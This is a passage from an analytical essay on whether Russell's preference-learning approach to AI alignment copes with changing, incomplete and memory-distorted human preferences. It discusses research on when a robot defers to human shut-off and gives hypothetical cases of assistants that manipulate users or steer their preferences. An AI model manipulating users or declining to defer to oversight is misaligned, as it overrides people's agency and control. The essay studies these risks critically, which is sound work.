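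Russell makes that choice with the phrase "who you are now", which gives authority to the present Harriet. A reasonable argument for this is that she exists and has to decide, while the happy farmer exists only if Harriet goes farming. If her later selves voted instead, the result would determine who could vote. But this is an argument about who should have authority, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics. Keeping the judge fixed also risks reward lock-in, where the machine holds Harriet to the preferences it was first set to satisfy.

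Carroll and colleagues adapt a harder case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life. Showing him movies of his possible future lives doesn't help, because he already knows this and wants to be a poet anyway. If his present ranking of those lives decides, the assistant should push him toward one that he will dislike while he is living it. Some people would say that this respects his ambition, and others would say that it wrongs the later Derek.

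Two more cases suggest that no general formula will settle the matter. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if his AI system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but if it does, she will feel energetic and want more nudges. Many people would want the machine to leave Bob alone but would at least consider letting it nudge Diana. Yet Carroll and colleagues give the two cases identical states, actions, transitions and rewards, so a rule based only on this formal structure has to treat them alike.

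Comparing the two movies may work better here. If Diana saw both lives in full, she might pick the one with the exercise even while too tired to want a nudge. Bob would probably recoil from his life as a conspiracy theorist. Their rankings of whole lives contain information that their feelings about a single nudge or video leave out. Carroll and colleagues accept that a more complete description could distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could get all the relevant information from people in practice.

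### Whether there is already an answer

So far Harriet has been able to say that loving farming would be worth 7. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose durian example anticipated Russell's, gives reasons to doubt that people can always make such judgments. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about most. Having a first child is a central example. A person can't know beforehand what being a parent would be like for them, and by the time they know, parenthood has changed the preferences they judge it by. Tasting durian is a much easier case because it teaches people what durian tastes like without changing what they care about most.

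The movies raise the same difficulty. Russell requires each one to amount to a virtual experience, but he also writes that every experience a person has modifies their preferences (p. 241). If Harriet sits through forty years of farming, she may come out with a farmer's tastes. Robbie would then learn from her choice what she wants after watching, which may differ from what she wanted before. The order of the movies might also affect her choice. A short summary would leave her tastes unchanged, but she might not learn from it what the life would be worth to her.

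One possible solution is to ask what Harriet would choose if she had all the information from the movies but kept her present standards. This resembles ideal observer theory, a view in ethics that asks what a fully informed and impartial judge would approve. Carroll and colleagues object that people can't reach such ideal states, and mention a version that requires the observer to be omniscient. Russell could answer that he needs only a fact about what Harriet would choose, not a way to show her the movies. But to identify that fact, someone has to decide which effects of the movies are information and which are changes in her standards. If she weeps at the birth of a calf and wants to farm from then on, it is hard to say whether she has learned something or her standards have changed.

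His expectation that a clear preference would emerge early is a better defense. Harriet wouldn't need to watch forty years of footage to reject a life of slavery, so the movie would have little chance to change her first. The claim that she already has an answer is therefore most convincing when the lives are very different. If she were choosing between law and farming, her answer could depend on how much of the movie she had seen.

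Other people's experience can supply some of the missing information. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a machine could learn how preferences change by studying many people, if people who share a state of mind tend to change in similar ways. From a study of former lawyers, Harriet could learn that 80 percent of people like her came to love farming, which would give her a value for p. She could also learn how highly they rated their new lives. But she couldn't learn from the study that the life was worth 7 by her own present standards, which is the number needed for U_0.

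### Lives that Harriet cannot rank

Even a perfectly informed Harriet might not be able to rank some lives. The two-movies test allows her to prefer either life or to be indifferent, which assumes that her preferences are complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people also have "preferential gaps", where they neither prefer one option nor value the two equally. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

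A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap in preferences from indifference. If Harriet were exactly indifferent between law and farming, an extra $1,000 a year for practicing law should make her choose law. If the choice is still just as hard, she was not indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments which found that people do have incomplete preferences.

Defenders of completeness reply that such gaps are irrational because they leave a person open to exploitation. Suppose Harriet prefers her current legal job to the same job at lower pay, but can't rank farming against either. She might swap her job for a farm, then swap the farm for the lower-paid job. Each swap looks permissible, but together they leave her worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, answer that Harriet can avoid this by refusing any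 option worse than one she has already turned down. This rule stops her from trading the farm for her old job at lower pay, and she can follow it without ranking law against farming.

Gaps in Harriet's preferences matter because Robbie may fill them without noticing. If he has to give every life a number, he might score farming 5.1 and law 5, then steer Harriet toward farming although she has formed no preference between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about machines that influence people's choice of career in this way because they are programmed to rank careers those people have not ranked.

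In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that forcing people to choose can also undermine a robot's reason to accept supervision. In their model, a person has several utility functions, one for each thing they care about, and can't compare two options when the functions disagree. A person forced to choose weighs the functions against each other, but the weights vary from one occasion to the next.

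For example, suppose that farming beats law by 4 points on meaning and loses by 3 points on security (my numbers again). Harriet will choose farming whenever she gives meaning a weight above 3/7. If her weight varies around one-half in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will say "farming" about 76 percent of the time and "law" the other 24 percent. Robbie sees her repeatedly contradict herself and may take her "law" answers for mistakes.

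That misreading affects whether the robot defers to the person. In the model, the robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot never does best by deferring if it is certain of the person's utility and believes that the person makes mistakes. A perfectly rational person can appear to make mistakes when forced to choose between options they can't compare. Benavoli and colleagues then let people say that they can't compare two options, and let the robot keep several utilities instead of one. With these changes, no other action counts as strictly better than deferring to a rational person.

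This is a good reply from within the framework, because it keeps the assistance game and drops only the assumption that people can rank everything. But it gives a weaker guarantee, that deferring to a rational person is "never dominated", whereas in the single-utility version deferring is always optimal when the robot is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues also note that where neither option is better, the robot stays undecided and takes no action. That may be right when Harriet is choosing a career and has plenty of time, but it is less useful when doing nothing also decides the matter, as when the only farm for sale will go to someone else tomorrow.

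### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even if Harriet could rank every life. A preference only ranks one thing above another. People usually form preferences from values and reasons, and a machine needs information about those reasons to extend the preferences to new cases. For example, Harriet might like forestry as much as farming if she wants to farm because she loves working outdoors, but she might not if she wants to farm because her grandparents did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines the results where possible, and then acts on a ranking that may have gaps.

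Russell has a fairly good answer to this part. His "preferences" cover everything a person might care about, so Harriet's love of the outdoors and her loyalty to her grandparents already affect which movie she picks. Learning her reasons would help Robbie predict her choice, and the three principles don't rule that out.

The complaint is stronger when it concerns what Robbie should aim for. If Harriet's preferences change because she has learned something, he can aim at her informed preferences. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some changes come from drift, choice or an oppressive environment, which leaves the later preferences no better informed than the earlier ones. They conclude that a general-purpose machine should aim to be a good assistant, by standards that people agree on. A good assistant would help Harriet understand her options, would not pretend to know which was best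 when she had no ranking of them, and would let her values develop without manipulating them.

That gives Robbie something to do in a gap, which a ranking of lives can't. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. They also leave it to society to decide what counts as good assistance. People would then have to agree on which changes in Harriet's values are acceptable, and they may disagree about that as much as they do about Derek and his poetry.

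### Treating a person's agency as a means

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, uses Immanuel Kant's ethics to object to the ranking of lives. Kant holds that people deserve respect for their capacity to choose their own ends and to act on moral reasons. Wright describes a patient who refuses a treatment out of fear of the pain, despite knowing that it would serve their overall good. A machine that acts on preferences over complete future lives might conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then use force or manipulation. In Wright's view, the machine would be treating the patient's rational agency "merely as a means".

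The obvious reply is that the movies show how the treatment comes about. Suppose Harriet is the patient, and she rates a life in which she decides to have the treatment 10, a life without it 4, and a life in which Robbie tricks her into it 2 (these numbers are also invented). If she won't agree to the treatment, Robbie should leave her untreated. He can still talk to her about the pain, and helping her overcome the fear would be the best outcome.

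Wright anticipates this reply and answers that even a machine facing strong preferences against manipulation would at best treat the patient like a child who won't take her medicine. The worry persists because, on this approach, Robbie should trick Harriet if she gives 6 to the life in which he does. Her refusal protects her only as far as her ranking of lives gives it weight. A Kantian machine would first respect her refusal and then help with her fear, whatever the scores were.

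Russell expects people to value their own agency highly. He writes that machines may well understand how much autonomy matters to people, and may insist that people keep responsibility for their own well-being (p. 255). He also doubts that machines will treat humanity like a child forever, partly because children can't switch their parents off. But he adds that "myopic, lazy" humans may disagree with the machines about keeping that responsibility. As a remedy, he proposes a cultural movement toward autonomy, which he describes as "human preference engineering on a global scale" (p. 256). He thinks this movement might need the help of superintelligent machines.

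This partly supports Wright, since it means accepting that people's preferences may not protect their agency unless someone changes those preferences first. The program could forbid Robbie from overriding a competent refusal, however Harriet ranks her possible future lives, but then satisfying her preferences would no longer be his only aim.

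## The experiencing self and the remembering self

The two-movies test assumes that a single Harriet ranks the two lives. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that each person has two selves. The experiencing self feels pleasures and pains as they happen, and the remembering self looks back on them and chooses what to do next. Kahneman's experiments convinced him that the preferences of these selves conflict. If he is right, Robbie could know both sets of preferences and still not know which to satisfy.

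In the nineteenth century, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would continuously measure a person's pleasure. The sum of its readings over an episode is the episode's experienced utility. Kahneman judged the remembering self by this standard, testing whether people would choose an episode with more pain over one with less.

### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students each do two trials with a hand in cold water, in an order that varied. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, followed by another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Each student then chose one trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 (69 percent) chose the long one. In a replication, 24 of 37 did.

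Nobody who wanted to minimize pain would choose the long trial, because it includes everything in the short trial plus another half minute of discomfort. The choice violates temporal monotonicity, the rule that adding painful moments to the end of an episode can only make it worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) write that this rule "has the force of a logical principle".

Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past episode mainly by the average of its most intense moment and its last moment. People give little weight to how long the episode lasted, a tendency called duration neglect. The students had rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 throughout each trial. The average rating after 60 seconds was about 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. In the long trial, it then fell by 2.65 during the extra half minute. If discomfort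 peaked at 60 seconds, a simple average of peak and end gives 8.4 for the short trial and about 7 for the long one.

The rule also fits the exceptions. Eleven students felt little or no relief as the water warmed, so their two trials should have seemed about equally bad. Six of them chose the short trial and five chose the long one. Of the 21 who felt clear relief, 17 chose the long trial.

Most students said afterwards that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which contradicted their own ratings. Six even thought it had been shorter. On average, though, the students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use this knowledge when choosing. One muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

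### Colonoscopies and later tests

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients reported their pain every minute. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients didn't remember the long ones as especially bad. The pain they remembered depended mostly on how much they felt at the worst moment and during the last three minutes.

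Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to improve those memories. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Patients in the second group rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the first group, and later rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, against 4.9.

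The gentler ending had a less clear effect on behavior. Over about five years, 53 percent of the patients who had it came back for another colonoscopy, against 48 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings. The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain, because each patient had only one version and the modified procedures were only about a minute longer on average. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives nearly the same total for both groups.

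Later research supports duration neglect more clearly than it supports a special role for peaks and ends. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's overall judgments. That is a large effect, but the average of all the moments predicted those judgments about as well. The effect of duration was close to zero. In the 2003 colonoscopy trial, average pain predicted patients' memories better than either peak pain or pain in the final minutes.

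Some studies found no peak-end effect, or found that the peak predicted memory but the end added nothing. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. The rule predicts that people will be less satisfied with a very desirable gift if a less desirable one follows it, but the researchers didn't find this at any age. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, a randomized trial, some participants got two easier minutes at the end of an exercise test. Their worst breathlessness predicted the breathlessness they remembered, and adding their breathlessness at the end didn't improve the prediction.

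*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews when the rule holds. The rule predicts memory best for intense episodes that have a clear ending and that people judge soon afterwards. For whole days and holidays, the average is usually a better predictor. Duration also matters somewhat more when something draws attention to it. Robbie therefore can't assume that one formula describes how Harriet will remember everything.

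### Russell's case against adding up moments

Russell observes that Kahneman seems undecided, saying both that the remembering self "simply made a mistake" and that "a theory of well-being that ignores what people want cannot be sustained" (p. 239). Russell develops the second thought with an example. If Harriet has tried both Pepsi and Coke and strongly prefers Pepsi, it would be absurd to make her drink Coke because secret hedonimeter readings had a higher total for Coke.

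Russell argues that a person's preferences need not follow the sum of momentary values. Standard models add up rewards, originally because this made the mathematics easier. Researchers later found assumptions under which adding is rational, but those assumptions may be false of real people. On page 240, Russell compares two sequences of pleasure, [10,10,10,10,10] and [0,0,40,0,0]. The first adds up to 50 and the second to 40, but a person he calls Harriet may prefer the second, perhaps because she judges by the best moment, and no theorem makes that irrational.

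Following Kahneman, Russell also says that memory and anticipation are part of a life's value. The memory of a wedding day, or of an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam, may help someone through years of drudgery. To illustrate, suppose that the sequences are five days long and that, on each of the next 20 days, Harriet gets one more unit of pleasure from remembering the 40. The second sequence is then worth 60, while the first is still worth 50 if she forgets the five pleasant days. Even a person who adds up moments should choose the second, as long as the sum includes the remembering. Russell suggests that the remembering self may be judging this wider effect, and that it is presumably the better judge of what Harriet will remember.

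Recent criticism of experienced utility strengthens his case. Kahneman and two co-authors wrote in 1997 that experienced utility is the right standard only where a "separate value judgement" makes it so. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, asks what that judgment could be. It would require measurements that capture everything relevant the person felt, including any fear or hope alongside the pain. It would also require an episode that could be added to a life without changing anything else in it. Read can't think of an episode that meets this second condition. A painful colonoscopy doesn't, since one that Read had as a doctoral student is still frightening to recall.

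Read concludes that, short of an entire life, there may be very few cases in which anyone can confidently use experienced utility to call a choice wrong. Even over a whole life, total experienced utility might miss something. The Vincent van Gogh of legend might have preferred a life of struggle to a happy, unremarkable one, even if the happy life had the higher total. This fits well with Russell's decision to define preferences over whole lives.

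However, Russell's example of the two sequences doesn't explain the cold-water choice. Harriet gives up four pleasant days but gets one wonderful day in return. The long trial offered the students no comparable benefit, since it was the short trial with more discomfort added. Someone who judged the trials only by their worst moment would be indifferent between them. To prefer the long one, a person has to care about how an episode ends or what it will be like to remember.

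The students could have cared about those things, but Kahneman and colleagues found no sign of it. None of the students' comments mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers conclude that the students chose the long trial because they disliked the memory of it less, not because they had decided to suffer a little more for a better memory later. Russell's argument shows that choosing by memory can be rational, but the students' choice may still have been a mistake.

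### A machine that serves one self

The practical difference is easiest to see in a painful procedure. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people read someone's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though the longer series only added five minutes of discomfort. Suppose Robbie is treating Harriet and can choose how the procedure ends. The last two rows of this table are invented, and the peak-end score is the average of the worst and last ratings.

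| What Robbie does | Ratings | Total | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops as soon as he can | 2-5-8 | 15 | 8 |
| Adds one milder period | 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 6 |
| Adds four milder periods | 2-5-8-4-3-2-1 | 25 | 4.5 |
| Gives a painkiller before the worst part | 2-5-6 | 13 | 6 |

Without the painkiller, a Robbie who served only the experiencing self would stop at once. If he counted only the pain of the procedure, he would stop even if the bad memory kept Harriet away from her next cancer screening. He might do better by also counting her later dread. For example, one milder period adds 4 points to the total, but it would be worthwhile if it spared her half a point of dread on each of ten evenings, or 5 points in all. He would still overrule her whenever she wanted something other than the best total, as van Gogh might have.

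If Robbie served only the remembering self and believed the peak-end rule, he would add all four milder periods. Because the rule ignores duration, he could also add another hour at a rating of 1 without worsening the score. With pleasant experiences, he would be tempted to cut them short, for example by taking Harriet home from a party at its high point so that a quieter last hour didn't spoil the memory. The gift experiments suggest that this might not improve her memory of the party. If he could change her memories directly, he would have little reason to care what had happened to her.

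Software designers can improve how people remember a product by changing very little of it. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, tested this with 56 students using a vocabulary app. They added brighter colors and humanlike cartoon graphics to the page that marked the end of the task, to the final check-in page, or to both. Either change made students remember the session more favorably, but only the students who got both did significantly better than the control group on the vocabulary. The nicer ending harmed no one in this study, but a machine designed to maximize ratings given afterwards would also be rewarded for improving the last screen.

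Doctors face a harder form of the question. Soon after the cold-water experiment, the philosopher John Broome asked in *More pain or less?* (1996) whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that doing this without telling the patient is unacceptably paternalistic. Patients would probably regard extra pain with no immediate medical benefit as a significant decision, and they can't refuse something they don't know about. But telling them might weaken the effect, and nobody has tested whether it does. Armitage accepts that the practice could benefit patients by bringing more of them back for screening, though the evidence for this is the colonoscopy trial, which found a modest and uncertain difference in return rates.

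The painkiller in the last row avoids much of this conflict. It gives the same peak-end score as adding a milder period, with less total pain than any other option. A sensible Robbie would look for improvements like this before choosing between the two selves. Sometimes there won't be one, and he will have to decide how much weight to give what Harriet says she remembers.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

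Robbie can't tell from Harriet's choice alone whether her memory has misled her. If she picks the long cold-water trial, she may want as little pain as possible and have failed to count the extra seconds, or she may want an episode that ends gently and have chosen well. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem, in which the same behavior fits different combinations of wants and errors.

Robbie can at least correct Harriet's factual errors. He could show her the two discomfort records, point out that the long trial contains everything in the short one, and ask her again. If she switches, he has good evidence that her first answer rested on a false belief. Russell's theory allows for this, since it treats her choices only as evidence of her preferences. If she still wants the long trial because she likes a gentle ending, Robbie has, by Russell's argument, no mathematical grounds for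 calling her wrong.

Kahneman and colleagues suggest another way to identify the mistake. They doubt that a student who chose the long trial would have kept his hand in the water if someone had offered him a dry towel after 60 seconds. That seems likely, though they didn't test it. But Robbie couldn't use such offers as a general test. A patient in the middle of a colonoscopy might also accept an offer to stop, and later be glad that the doctor had finished. An offer made during the pain leaves the decision to the experiencing self, so the response can't show which self should decide.

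People may give different answers before and after an experience. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a future memory. Yet their results imply that patients who had tried both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one. The possible error here comes from having experienced both options, which people usually think makes a choice better informed. The researchers write that the question of which preference should be authoritative "may not have a straightforward answer".

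This is a problem for Russell's two movies as well. Harriet would choose between the lives after watching them, so she would rely on her memory of the movies. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short, plotless films, from penguins at play to an amputation, with one version of each film three times as long as the other. The length made no independent difference to how people rated a film afterwards. If the same were true of the movies of her life, Harriet might rate sixty happy years no higher than twenty. A life is much more complicated than these films, and she would probably pay more attention to its length if Robbie mentioned it. But he would have to decide how prominently to mention it, and that could affect her choice.

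## Following preferences as they change

Suppose Harriet knows exactly what she wants and tells Robbie, but next year she wants something else. Russell says Robbie should then follow her new preferences. He holds that the three principles already allow for change, because they require machines to serve "the current preferences of current humans" (p. 241) rather than the wishes of designers who may be long dead.

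Russell argues from history that no generation should fix its preferences in machines forever. Sensible people today wouldn't want to live by the preferences of second-century Rome, which had slavery, massacres of defeated peoples, and gladiators who killed each other for public entertainment. People in the future may find some present attitudes just as repulsive, and Russell suggests the treatment of animals as a candidate. He allows that morality may only drift over time rather than improve, but thinks his conclusion holds either way.

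In an endnote, he imagines people in 2019 who distrust the "shallow and ill-considered preferences" of people in 2099 and want machines to respect the preferences of 2019. He compares this to a constitution that allows no amendments. If the people of 2099 decide "after suitable deliberation" to override the old preferences, he thinks they should be able to, since they and their descendants have to live with the consequences.

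This is a good argument against fixing preferences permanently, but it relies on two ideas that aren't in the three principles. One is that people have a special claim over what they will have to live with. The other is that people should deliberate before they override earlier preferences, so having a new preference isn't enough. Russell also notes that the people of 2019 might simply be the earlier selves of the people of 2099, so the argument should apply within a single life too. In that case, it favors the later Harriet, who has to live with what the earlier Harriet decided, while the two-movies test favors the Harriet who is choosing now.

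### Current preferences about the future

Many people alive now care how their great-grandchildren will live. A machine that satisfied those wishes as fully as it could might start working today to make sure that people in 2099 kept their ancestors' religion or language. It would still switch to the preferences of 2099 in that year, but by then it would have done much to determine them. Russell's reply therefore needs a further rule that machines must leave later decisions to the people alive at the time. He could answer that most people, on reflection, want to leave their descendants free. Even if that is true, the machine would leave the future open only because people today happened to want it open.

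Carroll and colleagues describe a smaller case of the same problem. Designers train a therapy chatbot on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who at that point endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Measuring people's preferences again from time to time may not help, because a person the machine has kept in the same state may ask to stay there.

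### Ulysses and Alice

Following Harriet's preferences is harder when her earlier and later ones conflict. Russell gives the example of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens, mythical beings whose song lured sailors onto the rocks. Ulysses ordered his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he begged for release. If Robbie were in the crew and followed Ulysses's current preferences, he would untie him as soon as Ulysses asked. Russell thinks it obvious that Ulysses wanted the sailors to respect his earlier preferences, but he doesn't turn this into a rule for machines.

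Russell presents the story of Ulysses and the Sirens as a case of preference change, but perhaps Ulysses's preferences never changed. Even as he strained at the ropes, he might still choose the movie in which he sails home. Robbie could then discount what he shouts during the song, just as Robbie already discounts what Harriet does in a fury. But if the song changed how Ulysses ranked whole lives, he would choose the movie that ends on the rocks, and Robbie would have no current preference to cite for keeping him tied up.

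Some psychiatric patients make a similar arrangement, called a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, which tells clinicians to treat them during a future episode of severe mental illness even if they then refuse. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) report that Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008. The person can't revoke the directive in the circumstances it covers, according to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*. The main concern, described in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, is how clinicians can be sure, when they act on a directive, that the person's capacity to decide is impaired.

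Robbie could similarly follow Harriet's current preferences when she is capable of deciding and her earlier instructions when she isn't. This rule gives the right answer for Ulysses, as long as someone can tell that he is bewitched. But *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that people usually intend Ulysses contracts to apply even when the patient is probably still legally competent, such as when someone with a drug addiction wants to give in to a craving. In those cases, incapacity can't explain why the earlier wish should take priority.

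Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a more ordinary case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Nothing suggests that she is incapable of deciding. If the assistant follows her current preference, her earlier request achieves nothing, although she made it for exactly this situation. If the assistant refuses, it overrules a competent adult's decision about what to eat.

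An assistant that follows Alice's preferences from day to day can even produce a result that she would reject on every day. In an invented example, she wants on Sunday to cook all week, so the assistant buys $60 of vegetables. On Monday she changes her mind, and it orders $90 of fast food over the week while the vegetables rot. On both days, she would rather have paid $90 for those meals than $150. To avoid the waste, the assistant has to predict on Sunday what she will want on Monday. It could then skip the vegetables or make fast food harder to order. On Sunday, Alice would choose to make it harder, much as Ulysses asked to be tied to the mast.

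Carroll and colleagues then change the story so that the assistant's designers have trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified at first. Because the assistant is now doing exactly what she wants, a rule based only on current preferences gives no reason to object.

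### How often patients' wishes change

Russell, crediting Wendell Wallach, claims that serious illness often changes people's wishes about end-of-life care. He gives no figures, and the research is more mixed than he suggests.

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70 percent of preferences were stable. Wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one. Seriously ill patients generally had more stable preferences than older adults without serious illnesses, which is some evidence against Russell's claim.

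*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients and came to a different conclusion. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

Part of the disagreement may come from how often researchers asked. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after any change at all. Among the 15 studies they rated as good, each additional assessment was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of unstable patients. This way of counting makes some rise inevitable. If each patient had a 10 percent chance of changing their mind between one interview and the next, 10 percent would have done so by the second interview and 47 percent by the seventh. But studies that ask only twice can miss people who change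 their minds and then change them back.

The strongest evidence for stability comes from a six-year Dutch study. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed about 5,700 people with advance directives, documents stating what care a person wants if they can no longer decide. After events such as a change in their health or the death of a loved one, about 97 to 98 percent said their preferences had stayed the same or become stronger. These people had joined associations that supply directives, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most. The researchers also asked people whether their views had changed instead of comparing their answers over time, and people may forget what they used to want.

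Murali and colleagues found that patients' broad goals, such as living longer or reducing pain, were no more stable than their preferences about particular treatments. This is a problem for the program, which would be helped if goals stayed fixed and only choices of treatment changed with the facts. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* also found unstable goals among frail older people. At least 80 percent of them gave stable ratings to the importance of each of five aims, including comfort and independence, but only 61 percent did so for extending life, which is the issue in many end-of-life decisions.

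Some of these changes are probably updates. In three of the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their wishes, and Robbie could help them by explaining the prognosis. Other studies linked changes to hopelessness, depression or distress. In those cases, it is much harder to tell whether a patient has learned something or now wants something different.

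Murali and colleagues also mention a study that asked terminally ill patients every 12 hours about their will to live and found that it fluctuated with their health and emotions. If Robbie acts on current preferences, an irreversible decision could depend on when he asks. He could ask repeatedly and wait for a steady answer, but he would then be following something more durable than a current preference.

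The practical advice from Murali and colleagues fits Russell's reply fairly well. They want doctors to prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, and to rely less on old documents. This works while the patient can still take part. But advance directives are mainly for patients who can't, and an earlier preference may then be the only one available to Robbie.

### Regret when preferences vary

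The program now has a formal result about preferences that vary over time. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, published in July 2026, Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, Mark Bedaywi, Michael Jordan, Russell and Nika Haghtalab study an assistance game with T rounds. Before play begins, nature (whatever determines Harriet's preferences) fixes one preference for each round. As in the basic game, only Harriet sees the preference, and both players receive the same reward. In each round she acts first, and Robbie responds. The reward is between 0 and 1 and depends on both actions and on that round's preference, so the game formalizes following current preferences. Robbie sees the reward but can't tell what a different action would have earned.

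In an invented example, Harriet wants coffee, tea or juice each morning and can signal only by putting out a red or blue cup. Robbie earns 1 point for making the right drink and 0 for a wrong one. They start with no code. Over 100 mornings, Harriet wants coffee 50 times, tea 30 times and juice 20 times. The best fixed code uses one cup for coffee and the other for tea, and it earns 80 points.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret, which for a chosen number α between 0 and 1 is:

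α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players received)

Harriet's policy gives an action for each preference, and Robbie's gives a response to each of her actions. The best fixed pair of policies is the one that would have earned the most on the actual list of preferences. If Harriet and Robbie earn 65 in the drinks game, their regret with α = 1 is 80 − 65, or 15.

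The guarantees use α = 1 − 1/e, which is about 0.632. This lowers the target from 80 to 50.6, so a score of 65 beats it. The target is modest, since Robbie could score 50 by making coffee every morning without looking at the cups.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues accept a lower target because a higher one would take too much computing. The drinks game has only 72 pairs of policies, but a game with 20 preferences, 10 signals and 10 responses has 10^30. They show that finding the best pair is at least as hard as the well-known problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible. The items could be Harriet's moods, and the sets could be breakfast trays that each suit several moods. With k cups, she and Robbie can use only k trays.

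A simple method shows where 1 − 1/e comes from. It chooses the k trays one at a time, always taking the one that suits the most moods not yet covered. Each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible total. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of that total. This fraction is always less than 1/e, so the method covers at least 1 − 1/e of the best total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method that works while the preferences are still arriving. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can keep regret low against a higher target unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

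With the lower target, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of possible actions. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If Harriet and Robbie agree on a codebook before they start, the bound on total regret improves to about √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds. No algorithm can beat √T by more than logarithmic factors.

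To get these rates, Harriet plans for both players using her past preferences and rarely changes the plan. Robbie learns separately how to respond to each of her signals, with a method that adjusts when her code changes. The codebook lets her spell out a new policy to him in a sequence of actions, so he doesn't have to learn it by trial and error.

This is a strong theoretical result, but it is some way from being practical for a household robot. Both players have to follow suitable algorithms, and few people would run an online optimization method in everyday life. The bounds are also weak in the short run. If their unstated constants were equal to one, neither bound would guarantee anything in the drinks game even after 10,000 mornings, or about 27 years.

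The rounds are also separate, so an action in one round has no effect on the rewards in another. If Ulysses wants to be untied in round 7, Robbie earns the full reward for untying him, and the model has no later round in which Ulysses drowns as a result.

### When preferences respond to the machine

The guarantees require the whole list of preferences to be fixed before play begins. The preferences can vary in any pattern, but they can't depend on what Harriet and Robbie do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also consider an adaptive setting, in which each preference can depend on the history of play. They prove that in some games every learning method's regret then grows in proportion to T, so the average regret never goes to zero.

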